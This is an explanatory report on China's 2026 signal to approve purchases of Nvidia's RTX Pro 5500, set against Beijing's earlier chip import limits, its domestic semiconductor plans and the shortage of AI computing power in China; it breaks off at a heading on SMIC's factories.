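# Why Beijing signalled approval of Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 purchases while promoting domestic AI chips

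## What did China's industry ministry signal, and how do we know?

In September 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) signalled that it would let some Chinese technology companies buy the RTX Pro 5500, a new graphics card from the American chip designer Nvidia. The ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many cards they planned to buy, and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases. This seemed inconsistent with existing policy, because the government wants China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry to run on Chinese chips. A year earlier another regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had told companies to cancel orders for a similar Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 6000D, as Bloomberg reported in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

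The public learned of the change from a single news story based on two unnamed sources. The ministry did not announce it. Much of what followed depends on how reliable that story is.

### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. An ordinary computer's main processor works through a few chains of instructions quickly, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. Nvidia first built such processors to draw video-game graphics, which require the same calculation for every point on the screen. They also suit AI because an AI model is, in practice, an enormous list of numbers, and the chip has to multiply and add its way through that list to produce each word of an answer. A graphics card combines one of these processors with its own memory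 (84 gigabytes on the RTX Pro 5500), from which the chip repeatedly reads the model's numbers.

Companies need these chips for two different jobs. One is training, which builds the model. The chips run the model on examples, measure the error in its output, adjust the model's numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeat. Pretraining, the first stage, uses the most computing power. Each adjustment uses results from all the chips at work, so thousands of them must exchange data constantly, and slow links can delay the whole job.

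Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The model's numbers no longer change and each request is independent, so a company can spread the work over many separate cards. A model too large for one card still has to run across several, and then the links between them matter again. A company pays for a training run once per model, but its inference bill grows with every request. Chinese buyers want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, according to *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), a summary of Reuters's reporting posted on the portal Ifeng (凤凰网).

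### The report of 27 September

The Information, a subscription technology news site, published the story on Sunday 27 September 2026. Liu's article, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, cited two people familiar with the matter. As background, it reported that Chinese AI firms were struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Reuters summarised the story within hours. According to that summary, carried by AsiaOne as *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), the ministry had recently asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to report their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, and had told "some Chinese companies" that the government intended to approve the purchases. Writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 吳 (2026) added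 in *中國傳考慮放行輝達新晶片採購 阿里巴巴.字節跳動被要求申報需求* that the plans were to cover quantities and intended uses.

The two named companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, are among the largest users of computing power in China. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs the chatbot Doubao. Alibaba runs online shopping and one of the country's biggest cloud-computing businesses, and develops the Qwen models. MIIT, which signalled approval for the American card, oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software. Its work includes building up a domestic chip industry, so it also has a stake in the Chinese alternatives.

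The request for purchase plans is weak evidence of a change by itself, because MIIT had previously put similar questions to similar companies to discourage purchases. *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) described how MIIT and other regulators asked companies to explain why they needed Nvidia's H20, an earlier chip for the Chinese market, instead of a domestic one. The stated intention to approve purchases was new in September 2026. Reuters's account is vaguer on this point, since it names ByteDance and Alibaba as companies that received the request but does not name the companies that received the assurance.

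According to other details reported that day, ByteDance was considering about 1 million cards, the supply planned for China was about 500,000 cards a quarter from late December, and buyers had until 30 September to place orders, three days after the story was published. On those figures, ByteDance alone could have taken the whole Chinese supply for six months. Reuters's summary contains none of these numbers, and they deserve less confidence than the signal itself. By 20 October, according to 凤凰网, Reuters was reporting a later delivery date, with Nvidia planning to begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027.

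As 吳 pointed out, nobody outside the government knew when approval would come, how many cards each company could buy or what criteria the ministry would apply. China had also not formally confirmed that it was considering the purchases.

Reuters could not immediately verify the story. *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500* (Stan, 2026), published the same day on the technology site TNW, had not verified it either. The many articles that appeared over those two days all repeat one report, so their number does not make it more reliable. Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters, which was also unable to reach the Chinese government. An Nvidia spokesperson did reply, but complained about "outdated US export controls" and China's own import limits without confirming or denying anything about the RTX Pro 5500.

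There are still decent reasons to believe the central claim. Anonymous sourcing is normal here because Chinese regulators tend to give companies such instructions privately. The people who told Bloomberg about the 2025 order against the RTX Pro 6000D also withheld their names, because the decision was not public. The companies' later behaviour is also consistent with the claim. In October Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (the owner of the messaging app WeChat) had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards. Companies that had seen a regulator cancel orders for a similar product the year before would be unlikely to order that many without some assurance from Beijing. This evidence is circumstantial, and it supports the claim that the ministry gave encouragement, but not any particular detail of what it promised.

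### Why a sale needs two permissions

An Nvidia chip reaches a Chinese data centre only if both the US and Chinese governments allow it. The United States requires an export licence for chips above certain performance limits, and the Commerce Department can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. Chinese regulators can tell companies not to buy a chip even if Washington allows its export. In November 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company was effectively blocked from selling AI chips in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says No Plan to Ship Chips to China Amid Standoff* (2025) reported that both governments were restricting its sales.

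US approval was not enough to get the H200, an older and more powerful Nvidia chip for data centres, into China. Washington formally cleared the way for its sale there in January 2026, and Chinese companies wanted it badly. But Beijing's hesitation was still the main barrier to shipments, and the Chinese authorities had the final say on whether the chips could enter, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. The United States later cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had shipped when The Decoder published *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States. Lutnick is an interested party, but the lack of shipments is consistent with his account.

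Washington can also block sales, because Nvidia cannot lawfully ship without a required licence, even if the Chinese ministry supports the purchase. The American controls also cover products well below the top of Nvidia's range. In its September statement, the company objected that they still applied to gaming products almost five years old.

The Information reported that some industry executives expected the RTX Pro 5500 to avoid the American restrictions. If they were right, Nvidia needed no licence and the sale depended only on Beijing, so a private remark from a Chinese ministry could matter a great deal. But the Commerce Department could disagree with the executives, and Washington can change its rules.

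The US permission is also easier for outsiders to check than the Chinese one. The United States publishes its export rules, so anyone can compare a chip's specifications with the limits. Chinese authorities conveyed both the order against the RTX Pro 6000D and the encouragement for the RTX Pro 5500 in messages to particular companies. They have published no threshold that explains why the first card was unacceptable in 2025 and the second acceptable in 2026, so outsiders have had to infer the reasons.

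### What Chinese officials have said since

The foreign ministry, which holds regular press briefings, has revealed almost nothing. On 28 September, the day after the story appeared, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke about maintaining a dialogue with Washington on AI. The short readout in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026), published by 每经网, the website of a Chinese business newspaper, does not mention chips.

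Three exchanges in November came closer to the subject:

- On 9 November a journalist from Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked about a Reuters report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong and that the mainland was in the process of approving them. Guo replied that China's position on American chip exports was consistent and suggested asking the competent Chinese authorities, according to 孟 (2026), in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*.
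- On 13 November Bloomberg asked about Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, was not aware of the situation, as 孟 (2026), in *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应*, recorded, and restated China's opposition to the abuse of export controls.
- On 18 November AFP asked for a response to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 to China. Guo said that China had already set out its position of principle many times, in the account given by 新浪网's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026), on the portal Sina.

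None of these questions named the RTX Pro 5500, and none of the answers confirms or denies that the industry ministry meant to approve it. The 9 November reply is the most useful because it assigns the decision to other parts of the government and does not dispute that an approval process exists. It is unclear whether the industry ministry or the commerce ministry has since formally approved the card.

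### Intention, approval, order and delivery

News coverage of Nvidia's Chinese business often runs together four events that can lie months apart, or never follow one another at all.

| Event | What it means | The RTX Pro 5500 at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to approve | Officials tell a company that they plan to allow a purchase. They can still change their minds. | Reported by The Information from two unnamed people |
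| Approval | The authorities permit a company to import a chip, possibly with conditions or a limit on numbers. | No official confirmation |
| Order | A company asks Nvidia or one of its partners for a stated number of cards. | Purchase plans under discussion, with a reported deadline of 30 September |
| Delivery | The cards arrive in mainland China and the buyer can use them. | None, with supply planned for late December at the earliest |

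H200 purchases had already stalled at several of these stages. In January 2026 the Chinese government approved purchases of more than 400,000 of the chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*. But officials were still deciding on the conditions, and one source said the licences were so restrictive that customers were not turning them into orders. Nvidia did ship some chips, but TNW reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had instructions to keep their first H200s in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), a repost of Stan's article, also mentions these instructions.

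Companies can also place orders before they have approval, as the reported September deadline would have required if the ministry had not finished its work by then. They then risk a refusal, which is roughly what happened to the companies that had ordered the RTX Pro 6000D. Even if the authorities approved the RTX Pro 5500 orders, Nvidia could not make enough cards to fill them. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* put the share it could fill at only 10%, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a far lower estimate.

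## How had Beijing restricted Nvidia chips before?

Before September 2026, the Chinese government restricted Nvidia chips mostly by privately instructing companies and approving purchases case by case. Its published plans and subsidies focused on building up Chinese chipmakers. Because few of the restrictions were in public rules, past cases, especially the H200, are the best guide to how reliable a ministry's private assurance is.

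### How Beijing favours Chinese chips

Beijing's quickest way to restrict Nvidia chips is to advise companies against using them, since officials can give and withdraw such advice quietly. In 2025, officials encouraged Chinese companies, particularly those that worked closely with the government, to stop using Nvidia chips, according to *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) in Fortune.

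The government can set firmer conditions on projects that use public money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers, to an official procurement list. Both measures apply mainly to the public sector and projects it helps fund, so officials would need other methods to limit purchases by ByteDance and Alibaba, which can build data centres with their own money.

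One way Beijing restricted Nvidia chips was to stop them at the border. Early in 2026, the authorities told customs agents not to let the H200 into the country, according to a Reuters report relayed in HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. This was a ban in practice, although Washington had just agreed to allow the exports.

On the supply side, MIIT invited companies and research institutes to apply for subsidies and other support to develop 22 computing technologies in which it wanted progress by 2026. The ministry listed them in *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign*, a notice translated by a research centre at Georgetown University. It wanted to make China's data centres faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient, chiefly for AI.

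A similar 2025 call for projects, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, set targets for AI chips. By 2027, a Chinese training chip should reach at least 90% of the half-precision performance of leading foreign training chips and be able to run more than 90% of large AI models. Half precision means arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which is common in training because it is faster than arithmetic on longer numbers. For inference, the target was clusters of chips that could serve models with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and begin answering within 200 milliseconds.

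### The September 2026 plan for electronics

The newest official statement of this policy came on 15 September 2026, twelve days before The Information's story about the RTX Pro 5500. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, released a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that runs to 2030. According to Xinhua's *电子信息制造业发展“十五五”规划发布* (2026), the agencies want the industry's larger companies to have combined revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan by then, and want research and development intensity, normally measured as a share of revenue, to reach 3.5%. They also want a large increase in the supply of computing power, but the announcement gives no figure for this.

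The first of the plan's 17 tasks is to advance integrated circuits along the whole production chain, and a later one is to strengthen the hardware base for AI. 人民网's *两部门印发《电子信息制造业发展“十五五”规划》* (2026) lists *guochan tidai*, or domestic substitution, among the methods, which means replacing imported products with Chinese ones. The plan also covers new chip designs for training and running large AI models, according to passages quoted in Xinhua's *“十五五”如何推动电子信息制造业跃升* (2026). The agencies also want to develop RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, which Chinese companies can use to design chips without licensing a foreign company's instruction set.

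Officials and state media presented the plan as serving security as well as growth. Liu Bin, of a research institute under the industry ministry, told Xinhua that the plan aimed for an industrial base that China controlled, without "chokepoints" where foreign suppliers could cut it off. An unnamed ministry official quoted in 科技日报's *电子信息制造业“十五五”规划印发* (2026) expected conditions to become less predictable over the next five years. Analysts cited in People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) saw a shift from piecemeal fixes to rebuilding the whole semiconductor sector.

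An earlier government plan for the electronics industry, translated in CSET's *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information*, already included more vigorous import substitution in semiconductors. In the national five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised better policies to support the first use of new Chinese equipment and materials, according to the extracts in 中国电子报's *“十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026). Such support matters for a new chip because buyers are reluctant to be the first to rely on it.

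Investors seem to have expected Chinese chipmakers to benefit. Shares in Cambricon rose 4.6% during trading on the day of the September announcement, and those of Enflame, another AI chip designer, rose 7% (Zheng, 2026, *多只A股AI芯片公司股价走高*). Many foreign chip shares had fallen the day before. One day's prices are weak evidence, but the market's reaction gave no sign that Beijing was about to relax its policy.

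The official summaries include no ban on foreign AI chips and no quota for Chinese ones. Because the targets are for 2030, the government could keep them and still allow some imports before then. The agencies behind the plan also handle Nvidia purchases. The industry ministry signalled approval of RTX Pro 5500 purchases, and the NDRC decides on the H200. The September signal is therefore unlikely to have come from officials who were unaware of the policy or opposed to it.

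### The order against the RTX Pro 6000D

In July 2025, Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that could also be used for AI and was designed to stay within American export limits. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards, Bloomberg reported. In mid-September, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies to stop testing the card and cancel existing orders. This instruction went further than the industry ministry's questions about the H20 a few weeks earlier.

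The official rationale, according to the Financial Times, was that Chinese processors were as good as, or better than, the Nvidia products that Washington allowed into China. Regulators had reached this conclusion after asking Chinese chip companies to compare their products with Nvidia's. Nvidia had deliberately weakened the products it sold in China to meet the export rules, so a Chinese chip could match them and still be far behind the best that Nvidia sold elsewhere, a distinction Gordon also drew. The government's project call from that year set a 2027 target for training chips of only 90% of the best foreign chips' performance, which suggests that officials did not think Chinese chips had caught up.

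Demand for the RTX Pro 6000D may also have been weak. Reuters reported that large Chinese technology companies had shown little interest in it, partly because they considered it expensive for what it could do. Bloomberg's figure of tens of thousands of cards is consistent with this, because that is a small order for companies of this size. In 2026, three of them reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. If few buyers wanted the RTX Pro 6000D, Beijing's restriction did little harm to China's AI industry and is weak evidence that Beijing would deny companies a card they badly needed.

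Relations with Washington may have influenced the timing. Days before the order, Chinese officials announced that Nvidia had broken competition law by failing to keep promises it made when it bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020. They had also demanded that Nvidia explain suggestions by American officials that its chips could include location tracking, which the company denies building in. Gordon noted that China has used competition investigations to show displeasure with American trade policy. The regulators may have believed that Chinese chips were good enough and also wanted leverage.

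### The H200 from January to August 2026

The H200 was a harder test of Beijing's policy, because no Chinese chip could fully replace it. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began to review export applications case by case. H200s made in Taiwan had to enter the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, before Nvidia could send them to China.

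Beijing first responded with the instruction to customs agents. Later that month, while Jensen Huang was visiting China, it gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval. HotHardware assumed a price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, at which 400,000 chips would have cost $12 billion to $16 billion. But the companies reportedly didn't place orders because the terms were too restrictive.

By May, Nvidia had still not delivered any H200 chips to China. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to the Reuters reporting in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026). Officials feared that large imports would weaken the effort to develop Chinese chips. They also worried that the extra handling involved in routing the chips through the United States might give someone an opportunity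 to compromise the hardware. Two recent supply-chain security regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, had also started a wider search for foreign dependencies in important technology. The American terms were a further obstacle, since buyers had to prove that they would not use the chips for military purposes and Nvidia had to certify that it had enough supply for customers in the United States.

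Beijing loosened the policy slightly in July. The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could expect permission to buy limited numbers of H200s. The companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The H200s were for training, while Beijing wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half the number approved in January. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the South China Morning Post had confirmed the general plan through its own source.

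The analysts quoted in Feng's article thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and give Chinese chipmakers time to develop better products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power in the near term. The reported conditions fit this explanation well, since capping imports, restricting their use and asking buyers to justify each purchase would let Beijing support training while protecting the market for Chinese inference chips. But Chinese officials did not publicly confirm these outside interpretations.

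The events of August fit the explanation less well. ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s on the mainland, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Washington had licensed more chips, but regulators wanted the companies to keep most of these outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. Hong Kong could not supply enough power to run the chips, so they could not ease the training bottleneck. Officials may have wanted to help with training, but they were evidently not willing to let in many American chips to do so.

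The Financial Times account, with 10,000 chips for each company on the mainland, also differs from TNW's, in which ByteDance and Tencent had to keep their first H200s in Hong Kong. The Financial Times account is more likely to be right because it came from two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters later reported deliveries of the same size.

### How many companies did Washington license?

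The best-supported figure is about ten companies. Reuters reported it in May, naming Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com among them. It repeated the figure in November in a report that AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Counts of licensed buyers can differ because some may include the distributors Washington also approved, such as Lenovo and Foxconn, which can supply those buyers. The number may also have grown. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a broader group of licensed buyers in mid-July, although deliveries were still negligible.

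Reports also differ on the size of each allowance. Reuters put it at up to 75,000 chips per customer and the Financial Times at up to 100,000, so the American ceiling for ten buyers was either 750,000 or 1 million chips. Both are several times what Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve in July, which is good evidence that by then the Chinese limits restricted purchases more than the American ones.

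### Where H200 deliveries stand now

A small number of H200s have reached the mainland, and Nvidia has stopped sending more. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, disclosed in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers. By early November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports, two people told Reuters in a report AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

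Companies also obtained small quantities through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The price suggests that the chips were in Hong Kong because of the import limits, not because buyers had lost interest.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and its forecast included no further sales. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

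Nvidia may have stopped selling AI chips to China because Beijing's import limits left it little to gain from adding to a stockpile that customers could not use. Another possible reason is that its new management was, in Caixin's view, noticeably more cautious about China. Harvey Jones, the new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress's statement covered licensed Hopper products, so it does not show that Nvidia had dropped its plans for the RTX Pro 5500, which belongs to a different product line.

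At $30,000 to $40,000 each, the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would represent roughly 60,000 to 80,000 H200s. That is consistent with deliveries of about 10,000 to each of several companies, but some of the chips sold may have stayed in Hong Kong. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $18 billion at the same prices, so most of them cannot have been part of the quarter's sales, and Nvidia or its partners probably still owned them. In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers.

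### How often did permission lead to delivery?

Chinese and American permissions for the H200 came with different conditions, and few chips followed from any of them.

| Permission | Who gave it | Main conditions | H200s delivered to the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 approval of more than 400,000 chips | Chinese government, agency not named | Undisclosed, but too restrictive for buyers to place orders | None by mid-May |
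| Licences reported in May 2026 | US Commerce Department | No military use, enough supply for American customers, a limit for each buyer | Very few by mid-July |
| Plan reported in July 2026 for fewer than 200,000 chips | Chinese officials, with NDRC approval of each purchase | Use for training, and an explanation of why a Chinese chip would not do | About 10,000 each for several companies by early November |

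Of the two Chinese permissions, only the one in July led to known deliveries. ByteDance and Tencent had chips within about six weeks of the report of that permission, so Beijing can act quickly when it wants to. But the upper estimate from Nvidia's sales is 80,000 chips, which would be only about a tenth of the lower count of chips Washington had licensed.

This record is a reason for caution about the RTX Pro 5500, although a different agency acted in each case. The internet regulator gave the 2025 order, the NDRC approved H200 purchases one by one, and the industry ministry gave the September 2026 signal. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the H200 system as one of individual import licences. It is unclear whether buyers of the RTX Pro 5500 need the same approval from the NDRC. If they do, the industry ministry's encouragement would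 not be enough for a purchase to go ahead.

The conditions also changed. In July Beijing let companies import Nvidia chips for training but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. In September the industry ministry encouraged purchases of an Nvidia card that companies wanted mainly for inference.

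## Why are Chinese AI companies short of computing power?

Chinese AI companies are short of computing power because their demand for chips has outgrown what Chinese chipmakers can supply, while US and Chinese restrictions have kept out most of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Nvidia supplied more than half of the AI accelerators that reached China in 2025. Chinese chipmakers roughly doubled their output in 2026, but had to replace those Nvidia chips as well as meet a year's growth in demand.

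The Information had linked this shortage to Beijing's import policy before its story on the RTX Pro 5500. In July, Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* reported that the planned H200 approvals would offset a shortage caused by soaring demand.

### Where the demand comes from

Much of the new demand is for inference, and agents need a lot of it. An agent that repairs a program may call the model dozens of times before it finishes, and each time the model must process a longer record of what the agent has already done. An agent user can therefore need far more computing power than a chatbot user, so demand can rise quickly even when the number of users does not.

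As a result, ByteDance has looked for AI chips well beyond the market leaders. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller Chinese chip designers, expected to deliver at least 50,000 AI chips to ByteDance during the year, mainly for inference, to support Doubao's growing number of users. By September the expected total was 100,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, a Chinese account of Reuters's reporting. Iluvatar had also passed on to ByteDance some chips it had meant to use itself. Iluvatar is only ByteDance's third-largest supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon.

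The largest companies had plenty of money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could more than double their combined capital spending in 2026, to about $104 billion, according to the investment news service China Money Network. Capital spending includes buildings, power supplies and networks as well as chips. But if their budgets more than doubled while Chinese chip output only about doubled, and the usual Nvidia chips were mostly unavailable, the companies would have had money for chips that they could not spend.

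The Chinese government is adding to the demand for the same chips. Fortune (2026) described a government-led plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the plan could run into the limits of Chinese chip production. State-funded data centres already had to use only Chinese AI chips. Ascend chips that go to these centres are unavailable to private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, so Beijing's support for domestic chips makes them scarcer for those companies.

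### Signs of scarcity

Buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, Benjamin Ho of the bank Maybank told the Straits Times (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from*). Ho was speaking after the United States tightened its rules in November, but a wait that long must have begun to build up earlier.

Prices had also risen before the ministry's signal became public. On 10 September, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter as saying that Huawei, Cambricon and others had sharply raised their prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) put the new price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. The table combines China Economic Review's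 figures with those from 观察者网.

| Accelerator card | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Roughly 170,000 to 210,000 in July, working back from the reported increase | Above 250,000 | 20% to 50% in two months |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 at the start of the year | Above 80,000 | At least a third |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 90,000 at the start of the year | Above 110,000 | At least 22% |
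| Cambricon 690 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 20% to 30% in two months |

The companies indicated some of these prices to customers before the product was on general sale, and the final contract prices may differ. Huawei did not respond to Reuters. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had published nothing about a price rise and that investors should rely on its official announcements, but it did not deny a rise.

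Together, the price rises, the waiting times and Iluvatar's decision to give up some of its own chips are good evidence of a shortage. The price rises alone would not prove this, because Reuters attributed them largely to the cost of memory, and a chipmaker whose costs rise will try to charge more even when demand is weak. But several competing chipmakers were able to raise their prices at about the same time, and customers with a good alternative could have refused to pay.

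### How many chips are missing?

The most detailed public estimate has Chinese companies supplying about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about 1 million made abroad, while demand would exceed 5 million. China Money Network published these numbers on 13 October. They probably come from the Financial Times, because Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, published the same day, credits that newspaper with a report with the same main conclusions, including that Chinese output had doubled.

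The supply estimate fits earlier data. Suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards to Chinese buyers in 2025, including about 2.2 million from Nvidia and roughly 160,000 from its American rival AMD, according to *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*, a news report copied on the industry forum SemiWiki. Tom's Hardware put Chinese makers' shipments at 1.65 million. If they more than doubled that number in 2026, they would ship about 3.5 million cards.

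| | 2025 (million chips) | 2026 estimate (million chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designs | 1.65 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 | More than 1, nearly all gaming and workstation cards |
| AMD | 0.16 | No estimate |
| Total | About 4 | About 4.5 or more |
| Demand | No estimate | More than 5 |

Chinese chipmakers doubled their output in a year, adding about 1.9 million chips, but Nvidia had sold 2.2 million in China the year before, so they could not have kept China's total supply at its 2025 level by themselves. On the October estimate, they fell at least 1.5 million chips short of demand. Without the 1 million chips that foreign factories made for them, they would have met only half of that demand.

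Chinese companies filled part of the gap with Nvidia products meant for other purposes. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that they had bought more than 1 million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards. According to China Money Network, these included the RTX Pro 6000D, even though the internet regulator had told companies to cancel their orders for that card in September 2025. The regulator's order therefore either lapsed or never covered every buyer. Companies were already running AI on large numbers of Nvidia workstation cards before the industry ministry asked about the RTX Pro 5500.

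Zafar (2026), in *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year*, reported a much more optimistic estimate in July from an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank, who thought Chinese shipments could reach 5 million in 2026, three times the 2025 total. If so, domestic supply would roughly match the demand in the October estimate. The lower figure is more convincing because it is more recent and because a country with enough chips would be unlikely to have year-long waits. The two estimates may also count different things, such as finished products in one and individual pieces of silicon in the other.

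China Money Network also gives two forecasts that cannot be right as printed. It expects demand to exceed 10 million chips "in 2023", which was long past. It also forecasts $193 billion of spending on computing power in 2026, but puts the three big companies' total capital spending that year at $104 billion. Both forecasts would make sense for 2027, and demand would then roughly double in a year. But it is only a guess that the years were copied wrongly, so neither number is strong evidence.

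Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported that analysts expected Chinese chips to dominate the market. That forecast does not show whether supply will be adequate, because market share measures each supplier's portion of the chips sold, not whether buyers can get enough of them. If Nvidia's sales fell to zero, Chinese companies would have the whole market, but their customers could still be short of chips.

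### Why counting chips is misleading

The estimates above count every chip equally, regardless of its computing power. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, an analysis from the German research institute MERICS. At that ratio, about 250,000 H200s could do the work of 1.5 million H20s. A shortage of 1.5 million chips could therefore represent several times more or less computing power, depending on which chips buyers wanted.

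The ratio also depends on the task. The H200's sixfold advantage is in arithmetic, which usually limits the speed of training, but its memory is only about 20% faster than the H20's. During inference, a chip often spends more time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory than multiplying them, so an H20 can be much more useful than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Some products are also harder to count because they contain more than one die, or piece of silicon. Cambricon's 690 has two dies joined in one package, according to a stockbroker's report quoted by 观察者网. Counting its dies therefore gives twice as many units as counting finished products.

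Analysts often account for these differences by converting chip counts into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H200. They multiply the number of each type of chip by its speed relative to an H100 and add the results. A million H20s would count as roughly 150,000 H100s. The October estimate did not use this conversion, so it is better evidence that a shortage existed than of how much computing power was missing.

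Beijing could have eased the shortage of computing power sooner by letting in Nvidia's H200 chips. In August 2026, Nvidia was holding roughly 500,000 of them, mostly for Chinese customers, and together they could have done as many calculations as more than 3 million H20s. The shortage helps explain why companies wanted more Nvidia chips, but officials had tolerated it for months to protect Chinese chipmakers.

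### SMIC's factories

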